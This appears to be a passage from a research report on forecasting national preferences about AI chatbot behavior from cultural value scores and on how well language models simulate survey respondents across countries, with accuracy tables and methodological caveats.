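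The analyst also has to make every choice, such as which value score to use or how many neighbors to include, without the omitted country's data, or that country's answers will already have influenced the prediction. A stricter version omits a whole cultural zone at once. Sweden is easy to predict when Denmark and Norway are still in the data, but a country nobody has asked may have no neighbors in the data.

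No one seems to have published such a test for AI behavior preferences. The closest is in *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari's study of whether people in 24 countries think AI is good or bad for humanity. They trained their main model on respondents from every country, but they also trained models on 23 countries at a time and used each to predict individual opinions in the omitted one.

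They scored the predictions by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person who considers AI good a higher score than a randomly chosen person who considers it bad. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| People from every country in the training data | 0.760 |
| Omitted country, average of 24 | 0.654 |
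| Omitted country, best result | 0.747 |
| Omitted country, worst result | 0.482 |

The first row is for a version of the main model that, like the others, didn't use people's positions relative to their compatriots. The model lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing when it predicted a new country. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the AUC was below 0.55, so the predictions were almost worthless. These four countries make up the study's religious-traditional group, where people who were optimistic about science were not clearly more favorable to AI. Since this optimism was the best predictor elsewhere, the models probably relied on a pattern that doesn't hold in these countries.

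The test is only indirect evidence of what people want an AI to do, because the models predicted an attitude toward AI. The models also used many survey answers from each person, which a developer wouldn't have for a country nobody has surveyed.

The AUC also doesn't show whether a model gets a country's average right, because it depends only on how the model ranks people within the country. If a model overestimated everyone's chance of favoring AI by 20 points, its ranking, and therefore its AUC, would stay the same. A more relevant test would use the same data to predict the share of people who favor AI in each omitted country from that country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

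### Predictions that surveys later checked

Inglehart and Welzel (2005) made the best-known attempt to predict the answers of countries that had not been surveyed. In *Exploring the Unknown*, they predicted where 64 societies would fall on their cultural map in the 1999–2001 surveys, including 12 that the project had never covered. Their formulas used a country's income per person, the makeup of its workforce, its years under communist rule and a constant for its cultural zone.

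| Average error for the 12 new countries | Formula | Giving every country the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional versus secular-rational values | 0.26 | 1.26 |
| Survival versus self-expression values | 0.42 | 0.67 |

These errors are small, since the map runs from about −2 to +2 on each axis, and they were no larger than those for countries with earlier surveys. The formula for traditional values was far more accurate than using the overall average as the estimate, but the formula for survival values improved on that average by little more than a third.

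The test may have been easier than it sounds. The published weights for income, workforce and communist rule come from an analysis of 64 countries, apparently the same 64 that the formulas were then used to predict. If so, data from the new countries helped determine the weights, and only the zone constants came entirely from earlier surveys.

The choice of zone also matters a lot. Inglehart and Welzel put Vietnam in the South Asian zone, and their prediction for its traditional values was off by 0.02 units. If they had used the constant for the Confucian zone, also a reasonable choice, the error would have been about 1.6 units. Their prediction for Vietnam's survival values was off by 1.15 units, the largest error for any of the 12 countries on either axis.

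Predicting a single survey question is more like predicting an AI preference. For the share of people who consider religion very important in their lives, the formula is

75.5 − 2.03 × income − 16.09 × zone constant − 0.585 × years under communist rule

with income per person in thousands of dollars. For a sub-Saharan African country with an income of $1,000, no communist past and a zone constant of −0.91, this gives 75.5 − 2.0 + 14.6, or about 88%, which is also the forecast for Kenya. In a trial on the earlier surveys, predictions for this question were off by 10.5 points on average. For the question of whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, the average error was 10.3 points.

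An error of 10 points is small for religion, because the forecasts range from 2% in China to 98% in Egypt. A forecast with the same error would be useless for the chatbot preference in the worked example, because if national shares have a standard deviation of 10 points, guessing the average for every country is off by only about 8 points.

The forecasts also hide differences within zones. For the question about men's right to a job, Inglehart and Welzel forecast 54% for each of seven unsurveyed countries (Angola, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mali, Mozambique, Niger and Zambia). For sub-Saharan countries with earlier surveys, they started from people's actual answers, and the forecasts ranged from 23% in Tanzania to 56% in Nigeria. The seven unsurveyed countries probably differ too, but income and a shared zone constant can't show how.

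These figures come from forecasts for 122 societies that Inglehart and Welzel published before the surveys of 2005–2006. The forecasts included more than 40 societies that the project had never surveyed, according to the summary of the version in their book, *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*. Inglehart and Welzel promised to test the forecasts when the data arrived, but no full comparison seems to have appeared.

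Other predictions have not been checked. *Predicting Survey Response with Quotation-based Modeling* (2023) used a model trained on quotations to predict that people view the United States favorably in Switzerland and New Zealand and very unfavorably in Iran. These predictions sound plausible, but the researchers had nothing to compare them with because the Pew surveys behind the model hadn't covered these countries.

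### Why unconsulted countries are harder to predict

Countries are not missing from surveys at random. Inglehart and Welzel explain that colleagues and funding were much harder to find in poor countries. Six of their 12 new countries were predominantly Islamic and three more were in sub-Saharan Africa, two groups that the earlier surveys had barely covered. The few Islamic societies in those surveys were unusually secular, so the researchers treated the Muslims of India and Nigeria as two additional countries when estimating the zone constant.

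Europe has a similar imbalance. *Representation of European Post-Communist Countries in Cross-National Opinion Surveys* notes that the rich countries of the northwest take part in these surveys most often and those of the south and east least often, for political and cultural as well as economic reasons. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) has estimates for far more countries than most surveys cover, but the estimates based on the fewest questions are concentrated in the global South.

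Data on AI preferences are even more uneven, because they come mostly from people who already use chatbots or belong to online panels. A country that hasn't been consulted is therefore likely to be poorer and more traditional than those that have, so predicting its preferences from its value scores means extrapolating beyond the data.

The prediction interval accounts for only part of this risk. It widens with distance from the average, as the first table shows, but it assumes that the relation is linear and the same everywhere. If demand for stricter chatbots rises with religiosity only up to a point, or if religious publics want them for a different reason, the true share could be far outside the interval. The four countries where the models of AI attitudes failed suggest this is a realistic concern.

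### Choosing where to survey next

Even a small survey can be as precise as these predictions. For an evenly split question, a random sample of 27 people has a margin of error of ±19 points, the same as the prediction interval when the correlation is 0.5. With 57 people the margin is ±13 points, the same as the interval when the correlation is 0.8. With 100 people it is about ±10. Real samples are rarely random, but flaws in the samples from the surveyed countries also affect the predictions.

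Value scores are more useful when combined with a few interviews. If a developer predicts a country's answer from value scores with an interval of ±19 and also interviews 25 people there, weighting the two estimates by their precision narrows the interval to about ±13. Reaching that precision with interviews alone would take about 30 more people. Multilevel regression does this weighting automatically.

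Predictions can also show where new interviews would be most informative. *From Local to Global* (2019) used a natural experiment on fertility to study how well evidence from some places predicts effects in others. It recommends that researchers who want to know how effects vary choose sites as different as possible from those already studied, because existing evidence is least reliable there. Muthukrishna and colleagues give similar advice for psychology. Repeating an American study in Yemen (a distance of 0.200) tests whether its findings generalize better than repeating it in Australia (0.035) does.

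*Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) uses results from earlier sites to choose the next ones, and accounts for having fewer participants at each site when a fixed budget is spread over more sites. Both studies concern causal effects rather than national opinion, but the same reasoning applies. A developer could start with countries whose value scores are far from those of every country already consulted, or where regression and nearest neighbors predict very different answers. It would also make sense to favor countries where the answer could change the chatbot's default and many people would notice.

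Predictions are a poor replacement for asking, however. An estimate for Niger based entirely on other countries' answers can't reveal a preference found only in Niger. Poor countries would also bear most of the errors, because surveys reach them least. People may also care about being asked, and even a correct prediction doesn't give them a say.

Filled-in numbers can also mislead later researchers. Suppose the correlation between a value score and a preference is 0.5 across 20 consulted countries, and an analyst uses the score to predict the preference in 80 more. If the scores vary equally in both groups, the correlation across all 100 countries will be about 0.79. A researcher who didn't know which numbers were predicted could take this as strong evidence that preferences about AI follow cultural values.

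## Can language models stand in for people nobody has asked?

Regression and nearest-neighbor estimates for a new country require answers to the same question from other countries. Without any such data, a developer could ask a language model to answer almost any question as a person from Niger might and have an estimate within seconds, without interviewing anyone. Models come fairly close to countries' published positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They do much worse on everyday norms, which are more similar than map positions to preferences about a chatbot's behavior. Nobody seems to have published results for preferences about chatbots.

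### How researchers make a simulated respondent

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a person from a given country or group would. Researchers make one in three steps:

1. Describe the respondent. The description can be just a country, or it can add characteristics such as age and education, or the person's values.
2. Give the model a survey question and the possible answers.
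3. Record the answer. Researchers can ask repeatedly and count the replies, read the probability the model assigns to each option, or have it state what share of people would choose each one.

Researchers then average the model's answers for each country and compare these averages with those from a real survey. The model's averages can be wrong in level (too high or too low everywhere), spread (too similar or too different across countries), or order (wrong about which countries score higher). Researchers usually measure spread by dividing the standard deviation of the model's country averages by that of the real ones, and order by the correlation between the two sets of averages.

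In this invented example, three models predict the share of people in four countries who want a chatbot to refuse a request.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D | Level | Spread | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 30% | 45% | 55% | 70% | | | |
| Model 1 | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% | 20 points too high | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 46% | 49% | 51% | 54% | Correct | 0.2 | 1.0 |
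| Model 3 | 55% | 70% | 30% | 45% | Correct | 1.0 | −0.47 |

A developer with survey data from a few countries could correct Model 1 by subtracting 20 points and Model 2 by multiplying every difference by five. No such correction would help Model 3. The correlation is therefore the most important of the three measures for countries that haven't been surveyed.

### Early tests with country prompts

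In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions for comparing a model's answers with those of people in different countries. Daryani and colleagues cite their work among the early studies in which models' answers resembled opinions in the United States and other Western countries.

Tao and colleagues then tested whether naming a country would help. They asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the map's ten questions, first as an average human being and then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. With GPT-4o, naming the country reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the country's real position from 2.42 to 1.57 units. Finland and Uruguay are about that far apart on the map.

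The prompt improved GPT-4o's answers for 71% of countries and territories, but its effect varied widely. The model's error for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36 units, while its error rose from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan and from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. GPT-4o's default answers were already close to those of Finns, and asking it to answer as a Finn moved them further away.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

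The most extensive test uses the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which covers 90 societies and 150 combinations of behavior and situation. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate each society's average rating of how appropriate each combination is, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, rather than answer as an individual. Each model made every estimate five times, and the researchers averaged the results.

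They tested GPT-5 first. Before testing the other three models, they publicly registered two predictions, one of which was that the models would make societies look more similar than they are. Both predictions held for all three.

| Model | Level (points) | Spread across societies | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.32 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
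| GPT-5.4 | −0.64 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.19 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models overestimated how strict people are, and the differences they estimated between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given act. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this. After correcting for it, the spread between societies in the models' estimates was still only 0.47 to 0.54 times the spread in the survey. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations between them to between 0.26 and 0.40.

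Doubling the models' differences might seem like an obvious remedy, but it would make the estimates worse. If someone has already corrected the level, the typical error, relative to guessing the same rating for every society, is

relative error = √(1 + *c*² − 2*rc*)

where *c* is the spread and *r* is the correlation across societies. With GPT-5's average figures (*c* = 0.49, *r* = 0.27), the relative error is 0.99, so the estimates are barely better than ignoring the society. Stretching them to the real spread (*c* = 1) raises it to 1.21. The best adjustment is to *shrink* GPT-5's differences to about 55% of their size, which gives 0.96. The models' differences are too small on average, but even so they are larger than such weak information about the order of societies justifies.

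About 70% of the survey's participants were students, and none of the samples was nationally representative. A model could therefore have described a society accurately but not its students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about students, its correlation with students' ratings was only 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general question. The samples also reflect real national differences. For example, their average belief in God correlates at 0.85 with the results of representative surveys.

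### Why a model can be right about each country and wrong about the differences

The last column of the table looks impressive, and testing a model in only one country would give only this kind of result. In an earlier study of the United States, for example, models estimated everyday norms more accurately than most human participants did.

Most of this accuracy comes from norms that nearly all societies share. For example, nearly all accept talking at a party and disapprove of kissing in a job interview. A model that gave the same ratings for all 90 societies would still correlate highly with people's ratings within each one. The next table illustrates this with invented ratings.

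| Act | Country A, people | Country A, model | Country B, people | Country B, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking at a party | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Laughing in a library | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Kissing in a job interview | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.0 |

Within each country, the model's ratings correlate with people's at about 0.98 or higher. But the model reverses every difference between the countries. For example, people in country A are more accepting of talking at a party than people in country B, but the model's ratings show the opposite.

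Within a society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 combinations 33% to 58% more widely than people did, so they weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. They exaggerated the difference between good and bad manners but understated the differences between societies.

Accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.16 for arguing and 0.07 for talking. All four models had higher correlations for behaviors that people consider vulgar. The researchers suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over such behaviors, making those differences more common in the training data. A model might therefore usefully predict which publics would object to a chatbot that flirts, but be almost useless for predicting which ones want a chatbot to argue back.

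Prompting the models in the language of the survey helped a little. In a test with 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and made the models' answers differ more between societies, but these added differences didn't consistently match the real ones. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation don't affect the comparison between them. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

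### Newer models on the map, and over time

Daryani and colleagues got much better results with the map's ten questions. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus what share of people in each of 40 countries would choose each answer. The models' average errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.24, on a scale where the average country is 0.40 units from the center. Without a country name, they ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. The models significantly understated the differences between countries in only three of eight cases (four models on two axes). The largest understatement was Claude's on the traditional versus secular-rational axis, where its spread was 0.65.

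One reason for the difference from everyday norms is that each axis combines several questions, so errors on individual questions partly cancel out. Another is probably that researchers and journalists have written about the map for decades. Abels and colleagues note that models may recover its cultural associations more easily than those of less documented subjects. A model's training data may even contain the survey results. If so, a good score partly shows that the model can repeat them, which it couldn't do for a question about chatbots that no survey has included.

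The models were much less accurate about change. Daryani and colleagues compared their answers with surveys from about 1999 to 2023 and found three problems:

- When the prompt named no year, the survey that best matched a model's answer was on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the country's latest one.
- In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement.
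- Six countries had reversed direction. In 24 attempts (four models and six countries), the models reproduced the reversal only four times, counting those that turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half the distance.

Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked four models to estimate how norms had changed over 20 years. Three of them predicted the direction of change no better than a rule that always predicted "more permissive". Gemini was right 65% of the time, compared with 56% for the rule.

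A lag of five years matters little for values that change slowly. For opinions about chatbots, it would reach back to before ChatGPT existed.

### Respondents built from real people's values

Abels and colleagues tried to improve simulated respondents by giving them the values of real people. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a real participant in the World Values Survey from the target country.
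2. Turn that person's answers to the map's questions into sentences beginning with "You". The wording tries to prevent unwarranted conclusions, for example that someone who opposes homosexuality is conservative about everything.
3. Ask the model a different survey question as this person, and record the probability it assigns to each answer.
4. Repeat this for other participants and average the probabilities.

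The researchers tested this for the United Kingdom and the nine places on the map's outer edge, using 12 models and 35 other questions, such as how much confidence people have in the police. In most combinations of model and country, the value descriptions produced smaller errors than naming the country or describing people by characteristics such as age, gender and education. Errors fell most for countries such as Ghana, which substantially narrowed the gap in accuracy between them and the United Kingdom. Simulating a small number of people was enough to achieve much of the improvement.

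This is good evidence that answers to the map's questions contain information about people's other opinions. Some test questions, such as those on the importance of religion and whether divorce is justifiable, were close to the ones used to build the descriptions. But the method beat the country label on most questions, so these similar questions can't explain the whole gain.

Including the aims people considered most important for their country, such as order or free speech, greatly improved the predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. The link between a value and an opinion in one country can therefore be misleading in another.

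Even with these descriptions, the simulated people within a country agreed with each other too much. The researchers corrected this in a separate calibration step. A common remedy is to raise the model's "temperature", *T*, which makes unlikely answers more likely but also tends to pull the average toward the middle of the scale. To keep the average fixed, they calculated each new probability *q* from the old probability *p* and the answer's numerical value *v*:

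*q* is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) × e^(*βv*)

and chose *β* so that the average stayed the same. Here is an invented example with *T* = 2.

| | Disagree (1) | Neutral (2) | Agree (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4% | 64% | 32% | 2.28 |
| Higher temperature only | 13% | 51% | 36% | 2.23 |
| Higher temperature, average kept | 11% | 50% | 39% | 2.28 |

The researchers chose the temperature for each question using people's answers to the other questions. The calibrated responses varied about as much as real ones within each country. But calibration leaves every country's average unchanged, so it can't fix the errors in level, spread or order across countries that appeared in the test of everyday norms. In this study, the improvement in national averages came from the value descriptions.

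The method also requires a values survey in the target country. Researchers could not use it to test whether people's preferences about AI follow cultural values. If they described simulated people by their answers to the map's questions and then asked them about chatbots, the model's assumptions about the views of religious or tolerant people would produce a relation between values and preferences, even if none exists among real people.

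Toubia (2025) tested "digital twins", or simulations of specific people. Detailed personal information improved the correlation with people's real answers, but the twins were no more accurate than simulated people described only by demographics. They did worse on political questions, and better for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Samples of chatbot users already include too many educated people, so digital twins could add to that imbalance.

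### Predicting what people say about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes the closest case to AI preferences, a project that compares models' predictions with the answers of Global Dialogues participants. A model receives a group's demographic profile and some of its real answers, then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new question.

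In the published example, the group is young urban women in the United States. The model is given two figures about them: 70% find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. It must then predict the percentage who choose each answer about emotional bonds with AI chatbots. Requiring all the percentages is good because a model that names only the most common answer could miss a large minority. Agnew adds that the comparison could show which communities models systematically misrepresent.

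The organization introduced the framework in 2025 and planned to use it across regions in 2026, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. It seems to have published no accuracy figures. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) notes that the organization presented the method in a series of public posts instead of a technical paper.

Even good results would not settle whether a model can stand in for people nobody has asked, because the test gives the model the group's answers to other questions and has it predict a missing one. No such answers exist for a country that nobody has consulted. The example also concerns what people may do with chatbots rather than what chatbots should do.

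Small groups also make predictions hard to test. Hadfield and Konya list 971 participants from 63 countries in the third round, or about 15 per country, and sorting them by age, gender and place of residence makes the groups even smaller. If ten people match a profile and opinion in the wider group is evenly split, even a perfect prediction of the wider group's opinion will differ from the ten people's answers by about 12 percentage points on average. Comparing models by region or over repeated questions would be more reliable.

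### Will better models close the gap?

There are reasons to expect improvement. Naming the country reduced GPT-3's average distance from countries' real positions on the map by 12%, and GPT-4o's by 35%. Larger models also tended to make better use of value descriptions. Eriksson and colleagues point out that models may already contain more information about societies than the prompts elicit. Stronger models have also appeared since their test.

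The newer GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 at ordering the societies (0.24 against 0.27). The difference may be due to settings, since GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 didn't. Gemini, the most accurate of the four models, also reasoned first. Four models are too few to tell whether reasoning was the cause, but running the same model with and without reasoning would be an easy test.

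The evidence is mixed on the common objection that models will remain least accurate where data are scarcest, which is where developers most need them. In the test of norms, errors were smaller in more developed societies (correlations of −0.52 to −0.77), but most of this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms are and how widely its ratings vary. The models were no better at identifying how societies differ from the world average for Western societies than for African ones, and were somewhat better for Asian ones. On the map, Daryani and colleagues found the smallest error for Iran and some of the largest for Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, where people write a great deal online.

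The more serious problem with scarce data is that nobody can check the estimate. A developer who knows that a model is wrong about Thailand can correct it, but without a survey in Niger, nobody can tell whether the estimate for Niger is accurate. More capable models could infer opinions better from what people in Niger have written on other subjects, but they can't recover an opinion that nobody has recorded and that doesn't follow from anything else.

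We can again use a number of interviews to measure how much a prediction adds to the worldwide average. Suppose national shares on an evenly split question typically differ from that average by 10 points. For a given country, a prediction whose correlation with the real shares is *r* then adds about as much information to the average as 25 × *r*² / (1 − *r*²) interviews with randomly chosen people in that country.

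| Correlation across countries | Example | Equivalent number of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Claude Opus 4.6, everyday norms | 1 |
| 0.33 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, everyday norms | 3 |
| 0.50 | Individualism and sparing more people in the Moral Machine | 8 |
| 0.62 | GPT-5, kissing | 16 |
| 0.80 | No example so far | 44 |

If models predict AI preferences about as well as they predict everyday norms, asking a model is about as informative as interviewing one to three people. Models could improve, but even one whose predictions reached a correlation of 0.8 would not replace a survey of 100 people.

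eWEEK points out that there is no shared standard for when a simulated public is representative enough. A sensible minimum would be that it predicts a country's answers better than both the average of the surveyed countries and a regression on value scores. Researchers could test this with the next round of Global Dialogues by recording the models' predictions before the interviews, so that no model could have seen the results, and by giving the models no answers from the countries they are predicting. A good first question would be whether an AI should override established rules, since value scores give a clear prediction there too.
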